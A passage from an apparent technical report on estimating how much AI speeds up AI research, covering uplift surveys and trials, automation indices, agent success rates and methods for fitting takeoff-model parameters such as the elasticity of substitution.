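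The survey also provides a rough estimate of v. On one of the value questions, the median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025 and reported 2 in March 2026, so uplift minus one rose from 0.3 to 1. If effective compute grew 13-fold over that year, as in Kwa's model, 1/v is 2.1, which is within Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2. When uplift is close to one, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. If the true uplift in March 2025 was 1.1, 1/v falls to 1.1, and automation responds about twice as strongly to capability. The same respondents expected an uplift of 2.5 in March 2027, which would put 1/v at 6.3 if effective compute kept growing at the same rate.

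Anthropic's surveys give much higher numbers. In March 2026, it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent claimed about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered projects they would have worked on anyway, which should limit the dashboard effect. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their answers. By October, users of its most capable internal model reported a gain of about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

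In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also considered the October polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not necessarily make the company faster.

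| Record | Period | Uplift | Share f under the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Early 2025 | 0.84 | None |
| METR's second trial, new developers | From August 2025 | 1.04 | 4% |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | 1.22 | 18% |
| METR's survey, value | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | 29% to 50% |
| METR's survey, speed | Early 2026 | 3 | 67% |
| Anthropic's staff poll | March 2026 | 4 | 75% |
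| Anthropic's staff polls | October 2026 | 12 | 92% |

### Code and the automation index

Anthropic's code records appear to show an even larger effect than its March poll. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added as of May. Under the simple formula, the eightfold increase would imply an automated share of 88%, and the 80% share would imply an uplift of 5.

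Neither conversion is sound. Writing code is only one part of research, and making code easier to produce changes how much of it people want. Redwood Research argued that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets them generate a lot of code with very little value. Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

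A better record would list all the tasks in AI research and show how much of each AI does. Epoch AI has published such a list, with six categories and more than sixty tasks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index built from the company's internal work records using Epoch AI's automation scale. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August 2026 Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

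The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.35 or 10, depending on which level counts as automated. A more sensible observation model would estimate how much human time each level still takes. If people spend 10% of the old time on the AL4 work, 50% on the AL3 work and 100% on the remaining tenth of the work, uplift is 2.2. It falls to 1.6 if the AL3 work takes 80% of the old time and rises to 3.9 if that work takes 20%. A time-use study of the AL3 work would therefore make the index far more informative.

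Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions another weakness of the index. Companies have no standard method for such measurements and may use AI to judge work that AI produced, as Anthropic does with its conversation logs.

### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks unaided. Its November report, *Research acceleration*, estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

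An agent's success rate differs from the share of work it automates, because failed attempts also take up human time. For example, a three-hour task might need half an hour of instructions and checking, and a person might have to redo it from scratch if the agent fails. At a success rate of 23%, the expected human time is 2.8 hours, an uplift of only 1.07, so the agent is barely worth using. At 46%, the expected time is 2.1 hours, an uplift of 1.4, which makes the agent clearly useful.

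OpenAI's rates also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If they learned which tasks agents handle well, success would rise even if the models did not improve. Harder requests would lower it, as in Claude's conversation logs.

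Use of the agents grew much faster than their success rate. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to an earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that the figure rose to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, when the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. By August, the typical research employee's agents were producing 124 times as much output as in December, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

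The spending figures are more useful as a measure of an input to research than as a measure of its speed. They show that agents are taking up a growing amount of the compute that many models count as "research". Research did not become four times as fast between August and October. OpenAI pays the cost of running its own chips, not the list price, and its researchers can start a dozen agents without reading everything they produce.

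OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what their team would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, uplift is 1/0.6, or 1.67, and the simple formula gives an automated share of 40%. This uplift is within the range of answers to METR's value questions, although OpenAI's staff did not have to estimate a multiplier. If the alternative was older agents rather than none, the total uplift is higher.

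The two answers together also give evidence about bottlenecks. In Kwa's model, losing 40% of the staff multiplies research effort by 0.6^α, and losing 30% of the compute multiplies it by 0.7^ζ. If both losses are as bad as losing the agents, the two factors are equal, and labour's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ), is 0.41. Kwa assumed a share between 0.12 and 0.35. One company's answers to hypothetical questions aren't conclusive, but they suggest that faster labour may help more than Kwa's model assumes.

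People still mostly choose what to work on. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, and high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both results, and the organisers mainly blamed the agents' poor judgement. If such choices take up 10% of researchers' time and AI can't help with them, the simple formula limits uplift to a factor of 10, however good agents become at everything else.

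### Self-reports and the measured pace of progress

METR's most direct evidence on the pace of research comes from about 11 weeks it spent examining internal data at Anthropic. The company's benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

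This is far below the 12-fold gain that staff reported, but the two figures don't necessarily conflict. With Kwa's exponent of 0.2, a true 12-fold uplift would speed up software progress only 1.6-fold. With Redwood Research's conversion, an uplift of about 3.5-fold would explain the 1.7 figure, so staff would have overestimated their gain more than threefold. We can't tell from the benchmark record alone whether staff overestimate their gains or whether faster labour speeds up progress only a little.

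The 2025 trial is the best evidence that people overstate how much AI speeds them up. Its developers took 19% longer with AI but overestimated the time they saved by 40 points, which means they believed they had taken about 21% less time. They therefore overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's March figure by 1.5 gives an uplift of 2.7 and lowers the automated share from 75% to 63%. This correction comes from only 16 people using older tools, and it could be larger in a quick poll or smaller among staff who use agents all day.

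The benchmark measurement covers tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI may be improving unusually fast, and the growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most, so outsiders can't examine it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the assessment's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

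OpenAI's comparable figure is much less striking. Its version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the whole field since late 2024. Because the estimate for the field includes other developers' progress as well as OpenAI's, the comparison doesn't show how much OpenAI has accelerated.

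### Errors for a likelihood

A modeller can include trials and surveys in a likelihood with one equation:

log(reported uplift) = log(true uplift) + log(b) + ε

The factor b is the bias of the method, and ε is random error. For the returning developers in METR's second trial, the published interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 for ε, or roughly 15% either way. The value of b for this group should be below one, because developers kept the tasks most suited to AI out of the trial. They also worked on open-source software, so a modeller estimating uplift at an AI company has to allow for the different kind of work there.

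For self-reports, b should be above one. A range from 1 to 2.5 would include the 1.5 from the 2025 trial and leave room for careless answers. Anthropic's fourfold figure would then correspond to a true uplift between 1.6 and 4, and an automated share between 38% and 75%. Polling more people would barely narrow this range, because respondents at the same company probably share a bias. For the same reason, a modeller shouldn't treat the March and October polls as independent. Cunningham and colleagues use reported uplift to test whether AI progress could accelerate without growing inputs, so an error in b would also affect that test.

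Modellers could enter OpenAI's success rates as changes over time within each task length, with an extra error term for changes in what researchers delegate. They could enter Anthropic's index through the human time remaining at each level, with a wide prior for AL3. Merged code, tokens and spending have no stable relationship with the automated share, so fitting f to them would mostly capture the falling cost of running agents.

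The benchmark acceleration belongs elsewhere in the model, as an observation of how fast effective compute is growing. Part of the earlier growth came from training compute, whose growth did not speed up. If training compute had supplied a third of the earlier growth, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.35 times as fast to make total growth 1.9 times as fast. METR's judgement that the acceleration is between 1.3 and 3 times reflects the uncertainty better than the narrower statistical interval, which leaves out doubts about the index itself.

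## Finding which parameters the data can determine

Once each record has an observation model, it is safer to check which parameters the records can determine before fitting the model. Two different problems can leave a parameter undetermined, and they need different remedies.

A parameter is *structurally non-identifiable* when different values give exactly the same predictions. In the revenue equation, adoption (a) and the sellers' share of the value (k) appear only as the product a × k. Doubling adoption and halving the sellers' share would leave predicted revenue unchanged in every month, so no amount of revenue data can separate the two.

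A parameter is *practically non-identifiable* when different values give different predictions, but the data are too few or too noisy to distinguish them. Suppose research effort is constant and β is either 0.3 or 0.5. After one year, algorithmic efficiency has reached 2.40 if β is 0.3 and 2.25 if it is 0.5. If a typical measurement of efficiency is off by about 50%, separating these values by two standard errors takes roughly 250 independent measurements. After five years the values are 21 and 12, and four measurements are enough. If the measurements all rely on the same wrong guess about training compute, they aren't independent, and averaging them won't remove the error.

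Modellers can use artificial data to check for both problems. They choose parameter values, simulate records with realistic errors and fit the model to those records. If the fit doesn't recover the chosen values, it won't recover the true values from real records of the same kind either.

### Why steady growth reveals only a ratio

The exponents λ and β in the research growth equation are structurally non-identifiable as long as growth is steady. To see why, write g_S for the growth rate of efficiency and g_R for the growth rate of research effort, and divide both sides of the equation by S:

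g_S = R^λ × S^(−β)

Taking logarithms and looking at how each side changes over time gives

yearly change in log g_S = λ × g_R − β × g_S

When growth is steady, g_S doesn't change, so the left side is zero and

g_S / g_R = λ / β

Steady growth gives one equation with two unknowns, λ and β. More years of steady growth repeat the same equation, so they make the estimate of their ratio more precise but don't determine either one individually.

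When the pace changes, as in the earlier example where research effort suddenly rises tenfold, the left side is no longer zero, and this gives a second equation.

Cunningham and colleagues use the ratio to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. The test requires the growth rate of research effort, which nobody records directly.

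### Spending shares as elasticities

Research effort combines staff, chips for experiments and chips that run AI agents. To calculate how fast research effort grows, a modeller needs its elasticity with respect to each input. Economists often estimate such elasticities from spending.

Suppose a company spends $60 million on experiments and $40 million on staff. If one more dollar of staff time produced more research than one more dollar of chips, the company could move money from chips to staff and get more research for the same budget. A company that minimises its costs has already made every such improvement, so the last dollar produces the same amount of research in either use. One per cent more compute costs $600,000 and one per cent more staff costs $400,000, so the extra compute adds 1.5 times as much research. If 1% more of both inputs raises research effort by 1%, compute must account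 for 0.6% and staff for 0.4%. The elasticities therefore equal the spending shares, and

g_R = s_L × g_L + s_E × g_E + s_K × g_K

where s is an input's share of research spending, L is staff, E is compute for experiments and K is compute for running AI on research tasks.

The shares barely matter when all inputs grow at similar rates. Staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share and staff growth of 2.5-fold, research effort grows threefold a year, which is the figure they use. With any salary share from 10% to 90%, research effort would grow between 2.6-fold and 3.2-fold a year.

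The shares matter when one input grows much faster than the rest. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. No company has published the share of its research spending that goes to this use. If that share rose from 0.05% to 5%, a modeller who applied the final share to the whole six months would conclude that research effort grew about 2.2-fold. Using the share at each moment gives about 1.8-fold. With efficiency still tripling every year, g_S/g_R would be 0.7 by the first method and 0.9 by the second.

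The argument also assumes that companies can buy as much of each input as they want. During a chip shortage, a company may spend 60% of its budget on compute when it would like to spend 80%. One more dollar of compute would then produce more research than one more dollar of staff time, so compute's share of spending understates the elasticity of research to compute.

Companies may also misjudge what an input is worth, in which case the shares reflect their beliefs. This could plausibly happen with AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. A company that kept spending beyond that point would have a high spending share for agents and an elasticity close to zero.

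### The 15% test

In the last link, from efficiency back to research effort, more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold (one unit of the natural logarithm). Cunningham and colleagues assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by the same amount. This assumption would fail if new algorithms worked best in large training runs, although Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the size of that effect depends on how companies measure progress.

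Let q be the rise in the logarithm of research effort from one more index point. With all outside inputs fixed, research effort grows only because AI improves, so

g_R = 6.5 × q × g_S

Putting this into the equation for the change in g_S gives

yearly change in log g_S = (6.5 × q × λ − β) × g_S

Growth accelerates if the bracket is positive, which requires

(λ/β) × 6.5 × q > 1

Cunningham and colleagues take λ/β to be 1, since efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The condition is then q > 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more index point has to raise research effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research roughly 15% more productive to meet the condition.

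To estimate the actual gain, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at that time, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or about 9% per point. The feedback loop has 56% of the strength it needs. A gain of about 12-fold over the same 16 points would have been enough.

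A loop that fails the test can still speed up progress substantially. If outside inputs keep growing at a constant rate and the loop stays at 56% of the required strength, efficiency growth does not accelerate indefinitely, but it eventually settles at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the rate it would have without any help from AI.

The test also avoids the structural problem, because λ and β enter it only as a ratio and the two capability terms enter it only as a product. If Epoch AI stretched its index so that every gap between models doubled, 6.5 would become 13 and q would halve, but their product would be unchanged.

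However, the ratio doesn't determine how quickly progress would accelerate. If a loop is 50% stronger than acceleration requires and efficiency initially triples every year, the growth rate takes 2.3 years to double when λ and β are both 0.4, but 1.1 years when they are both 0.8. A history of steady growth fits both pairs of values equally well.

### How the answer changes with the inputs

The 15% threshold depends on how fast efficiency is growing, and published estimates vary widely. In the following table, research effort grows threefold a year, and the values for efficiency growth are Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold, the two ends of Ho's 80% interval, and the threefold figure from Cunningham and colleagues.

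| Growth of efficiency per year | λ/β | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% |

The estimated gain of 9% fails the test in the first two rows and passes in the last two. Cunningham and colleagues list Ho's 10-fold estimate but use a threefold estimate, which covers only pretraining and dates from 2024. Better figures for training compute would narrow the range. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That is only an upper limit, and many used far less.

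The 9% is no more reliable, because it comes from a staff poll. Given the previous section's correction for self-reports, the true gain could be anywhere from 1.6-fold to fourfold. At the lower end, each point corresponds to a gain of only 3%. The poll was also about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain would pass the test if it came from fewer than nine points.

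Staff productivity is also only one input to research effort. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and compute doesn't change, making staff four times as productive raises research effort 1.6-fold (4^(1/3)), which is again 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that 9% is more likely to be too high than too low, because of both the self-reports and the role of compute.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the gain per point. Suppose the first ten points raised research effort by only 30% in total, and the last six brought the total gain to fourfold. The average is still 9% per point, but the last six points raised effort by 21% each, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point probably has been increasing. Measurements at only two dates can't show such a change, but this is a practical problem that repeated measurements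 could solve.

The paper also suggests estimating q from spending. It treats AI labour as the number of AI researchers multiplied by capability raised to a power γ (not the γ in the revenue equation), which makes q equal to γ × s_K. Older research on the trade-off between training models and running them puts γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would pass the 15% test only if it spent more than half its research budget on running AI, and at 0.15 it couldn't pass even if it spent the whole budget that way.

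Companies don't publish s_K, and the available figures give only a rough idea of it. At October's rate of use, the median OpenAI researcher would use about $600,000 of AI over 250 working days at list prices. A modeller would still need to know OpenAI's actual costs and how much it spends on the rest of its research.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The calculation of λ/β requires steady growth, and recent data from OpenAI cast doubt on that. *Pretraining loss* measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in unseen text, before later training such as reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports its models' losses on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, GPT-4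 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40%, and the later model gave it 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's published results, leaving out an internal model. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

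How much faster efficiency is growing when loss falls faster depends on how loss varies with effective compute. If loss fell linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a company whose effective compute had been doubling every year would now be increasing it 137-fold a year. But the true relationship probably curves, because some of the text is impossible to predict, which puts an unknown floor under loss. Suppose the distance to the floor is inversely proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.1. A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 then takes 14 times as much effective compute if the floor is at 0.3, and more than 500 times as much if it is at 0.6.

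An acceleration of any size changes the estimate of λ/β. Without steady growth, the earlier equation becomes

λ/β = g_S/g_R + (yearly change in log g_S) / (β × g_R)

Suppose efficiency and research effort are both tripling every year, but the growth rate of efficiency is itself rising by half each year. The steady-growth formula still gives a return of 1. The corrected return is 1.9 if β is 0.4, which lowers the threshold to 8%, and 1.5 if β is 0.8, which lowers it to 11%. The 9% estimate would exceed the first threshold but not the second, so the result now depends on β, which data from steady growth could not determine.

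This correction is valid only if the acceleration came from the process in the equation. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests more specifically that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated human research along with chips it had not yet put to full use. In that case, much of the progress in 2026 resulted from research effort in 2024 and 2025. A modeller who compared it with effort in 2026 would get the wrong λ/β, and the pace should fall again once the backlog is gone.

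The apparent break may also be partly an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not account for this. The test sample is also small. However, the tokenizer changed well before the 2026 break, so the change could have distorted the earlier slope but could not by itself have caused the steep fall since February.

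A bigger limitation of the loss record is that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) discusses for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, as IT之家 reports. If the slope of 6.5 applies to that version too, the 22-point gap corresponds to about a 30-fold increase in effective compute, while the loss record shows a gain close to zero. A modeller could therefore find rapid progress or near-stagnation over the same period, depending on which record they used.

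Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by contrast, found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers started using more compute to run models, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning within the same few months, so the timing can't show how much each contributed to the speedup.

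*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up only once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024, when its AI could do little to help researchers, and Anthropic did so in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning may therefore explain both speedups, with Anthropic benefiting a year after OpenAI. METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's speedup to AI assistance. If nostalgebraist is right, steady growth has resumed at a higher rate, and a modeller could estimate λ/β separately before and after each speedup.

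METR has since offered a hypothesis for why OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend while two capability indices do not. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Spending shares give the elasticities of research effort at one moment. To predict what happens when AI researchers become plentiful, a modeller also needs to know how those elasticities change, which depends on how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures this and equals 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the parameter introduced earlier. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

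Once AI can do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the conditions for indefinite acceleration depend on σ. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates indefinitely when λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, the shortage of chips caps research effort, and indefinite acceleration would require discoveries to get easier as they accumulate, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Tadepalli derives a similar ceiling for the case where compute is unlimited but people still have to do some of the tasks.

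Whitfill and Wu's method again assumes that companies minimise costs. When researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a company should use more compute per researcher. The size of this response reveals σ:

log(compute per researcher) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is about 2 if compute per researcher rises by 20% when wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. In this version, the estimate of σ is 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. With equal weights on labour and compute and no new chips, ten times as much labour would raise research effort 4.6-fold.

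The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. As those models grow, each useful experiment takes more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore measured the number of near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, which adds a term to the equation:

log(compute per researcher) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × log(training compute) + constant

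In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, ten times as much labour with no extra experiments would add nothing.

| Data used | σ, first version | σ, with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
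| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the last row, even the first version gives a σ below 1, although the margin of error includes 1 and Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check. So the evidence that labour can replace compute depends on both how they calculate prices and which equation they choose.

With the larger of the two published standard errors, the 95% range is about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. More observations of the same kind would narrow both ranges but would not show which equation is right.

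The larger problem is that Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. If a company triples its training compute, its research compute also triples in the dataset, and it appears able to run only as many experiments as before. The second version therefore can't measure how companies respond when they can run more experiments. Its estimate of σ depends entirely on how staff numbers changed with wages and compute prices, after accounting for training compute.

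The ratio itself is also doubtful. Epoch AI later estimated that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went to the final training runs of released models, counting experiments and unreleased models as research. That would make research compute about nine times training compute instead of a third of it. A different ratio wouldn't affect σ if it were the same for every company and year, because the constant in the equation would absorb it, but a ratio that changed over time would affect both estimates.

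Even accurate compute figures might not have been enough, because chips became cheaper, researchers' pay rose and training runs grew over the same decade. A company may have used more compute per researcher because compute was cheap or because larger models required it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need cases in which prices changed but the size of training runs did not, and the data from four fast-growing companies contained very few.

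## Fitting the parameters

Suppose a company's revenue grows 7.4-fold in a year. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2.0, and taking logarithms turns the product in the revenue equation into a sum. If prices, supply and accounting stay the same,

growth in log revenue = g + a

where g is the growth that comes from more capable AI and a, in this example, is the growth that comes from wider adoption. Before looking at revenue, the modeller expects g to be 1.0 ± 0.5 and a to be 0.5 ± 0.5. The revenue figure has an error of ± 0.2. All of these margins are standard deviations of normal distributions.

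The priors predict growth of 1.5, so the observed 2.0 is 0.5 higher than expected. Bayes' rule divides this surprise in proportion to the variance of each quantity, which is its standard deviation squared:

share assigned to g = 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.46

posterior mean of g = 1.0 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 1.23

Adoption also accounts for 46% of the surprise, and error in the revenue figure accounts for the remaining 7%. The posterior for g is 1.23 ± 0.37, only slightly narrower than the prior. The sum g + a is much more precise, at 1.96 ± 0.19, because if g is too high then a is too low by nearly the same amount.

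| What the modeller uses | g |
|---|---|
| Prior only | 1.00 ± 0.50 |
| Revenue with an error of 0.2 | 1.23 ± 0.37 |
| Revenue with no error | 1.25 ± 0.35 |
| Revenue with an error of 0.2, a fixed at 0.5 | 1.43 ± 0.19 |
| Revenue with an error of 0.2, a fixed at 1.0 | 1.00 ± 0.19 |

Perfect revenue data would barely improve the estimate. Fixing a at 0.5 makes it much more precise, but the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption. Fixing a at 1.0, which is also quite plausible under the prior, would give an equally precise estimate more than two standard deviations lower.

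### Fitting a simulator

This example has an exact solution because it only adds normal distributions. Takeoff models contain feedback loops, so modellers have to fit them by running them many times.

Kwa's model is one of the easier ones to fit because it contains no random events, so one run is enough to give the predicted records for a set of parameters. The error terms in the observation models then give the likelihood of the real records. *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a standard algorithm, repeatedly proposes a small change to the parameters. It always accepts a change that raises the prior times the likelihood, and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. After enough steps, the parameter values it has visited form a sample from the posterior.

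The likelihood is hard to calculate if the simulation includes random events that nobody records, like the gust of wind in the ball example. For instance, a modeller might let research breakthroughs arrive at random dates. The same parameters would then produce a different revenue path on every run, and the likelihood would be an average over every possible sequence of breakthroughs. Several methods avoid calculating that average.

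**Matching simulated moments.** The modeller reduces the records to a few summary numbers, or *moments*, such as average revenue growth and the change in growth from one year to the next. For each trial set of parameters, the modeller runs the simulator perhaps 100 times and compares the average simulated moments with the real ones, giving more weight to those measured more precisely. A search algorithm then adjusts the parameters to minimise the total gap, which would take tens of thousands of runs for a few hundred trial sets.

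Epoch AI used a one-moment version of this method for GATE when it solved for the starting share of automated tasks that reproduced actual compute spending. The basic method ignores priors and returns a single best-fitting point. In the revenue example, g = 2.0 with a = 0 fits as well as g = 0.5 with a = 1.5, and the search would return whichever it reached first. The method therefore suits a takeoff model only after the modeller has fixed or combined the parameters that the data cannot distinguish.

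**Rejecting poor simulations.** In *approximate Bayesian computation*, the modeller draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps the draw if the simulated records are close enough to the real ones. The kept draws are approximately a sample from the posterior. In the revenue example, if the modeller kept every simulation within 0.1 of the observed 2.0, about 86 draws out of 1,000 would remain.

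The number of draws needed rises steeply with the number of records. With six unrelated records, each as hard to match as this one, only about one draw in 2.5 million would survive. Modellers can accept looser matches, which makes the posterior too wide, or start with a loose match and tighten it in stages, making new draws near the survivors each time. The method suits a fast model and a few rough records. Davidson's 2023 rule, which redrew any parameters that implied too much work had already been automated, was a simple form of this method.

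**Ruling out implausible regions.** *History matching* is designed for slow simulators. The modeller runs the simulator at a few hundred well-spread settings and trains an *emulator*, a cheap statistical approximation that predicts the output at other settings and estimates its own error. The modeller then calculates an implausibility score for millions of settings:

implausibility = |record − prediction| / √(record error² + emulator error² + model discrepancy²)

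The modeller discards settings that score above 3, runs the simulator again in the remaining region and trains a better emulator. The modeller repeats this process until the region stops shrinking.

To set the discrepancy term, the modeller has to decide in advance how wrong the model might be. In the revenue example, which needs no emulator, the model predicts growth of 1.0 when g = 0.5 and a = 0.5, but the observed value is 2.0. If the modeller assumes that only the record can be wrong, the implausibility is 5 and the modeller rules the setting out. With a discrepancy of 0.3, the implausibility falls to 2.8 and the modeller keeps the setting.

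A common rule of thumb for history matching is ten runs per parameter in each round, or 370 for GATE's 37 core inputs. That is few enough to make the method a good choice for GATE, where each run requires a search for an entire investment plan. History matching doesn't assign probabilities to the settings that remain. But it can rule out every setting, in which case either the model is wrong or the modeller has understated the errors.

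In **neural posterior estimation**, the modeller draws many parameter sets from the prior, simulates records for each, and trains a neural network to predict the distribution of the parameters from the records. The modeller then runs the trained network on the real records. In the revenue example, the network would learn to give an estimate of 1.0 plus 0.46 for each unit by which growth exceeds 1.5, with a margin of ± 0.37.

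Training often takes tens of thousands of simulations, but the trained network can process a new record in under a second. The method suits a small, fast model such as Kwa's, especially if the modeller wants to update it every month. The main danger is that a real record may be unlike any of the simulated ones. If the simulations left out reporting errors and the real record included OpenAI's mistaken $70 billion run rate, the network might return a narrow posterior in the wrong place. Modellers can check whether the network's 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time on simulated records with known parameters, as they should, but this test cannot detect an error in the takeoff model itself.

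### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project relies much more on judgement. Its original model used time horizons to set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved executive director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added coding uplift and revenue as alternative *anchors*, meaning records used to set the required effective compute. They wanted alternatives because the time-horizon anchor depends heavily on a guessed threshold, which might not be finite, and on the shape of the trend, which is disputed.

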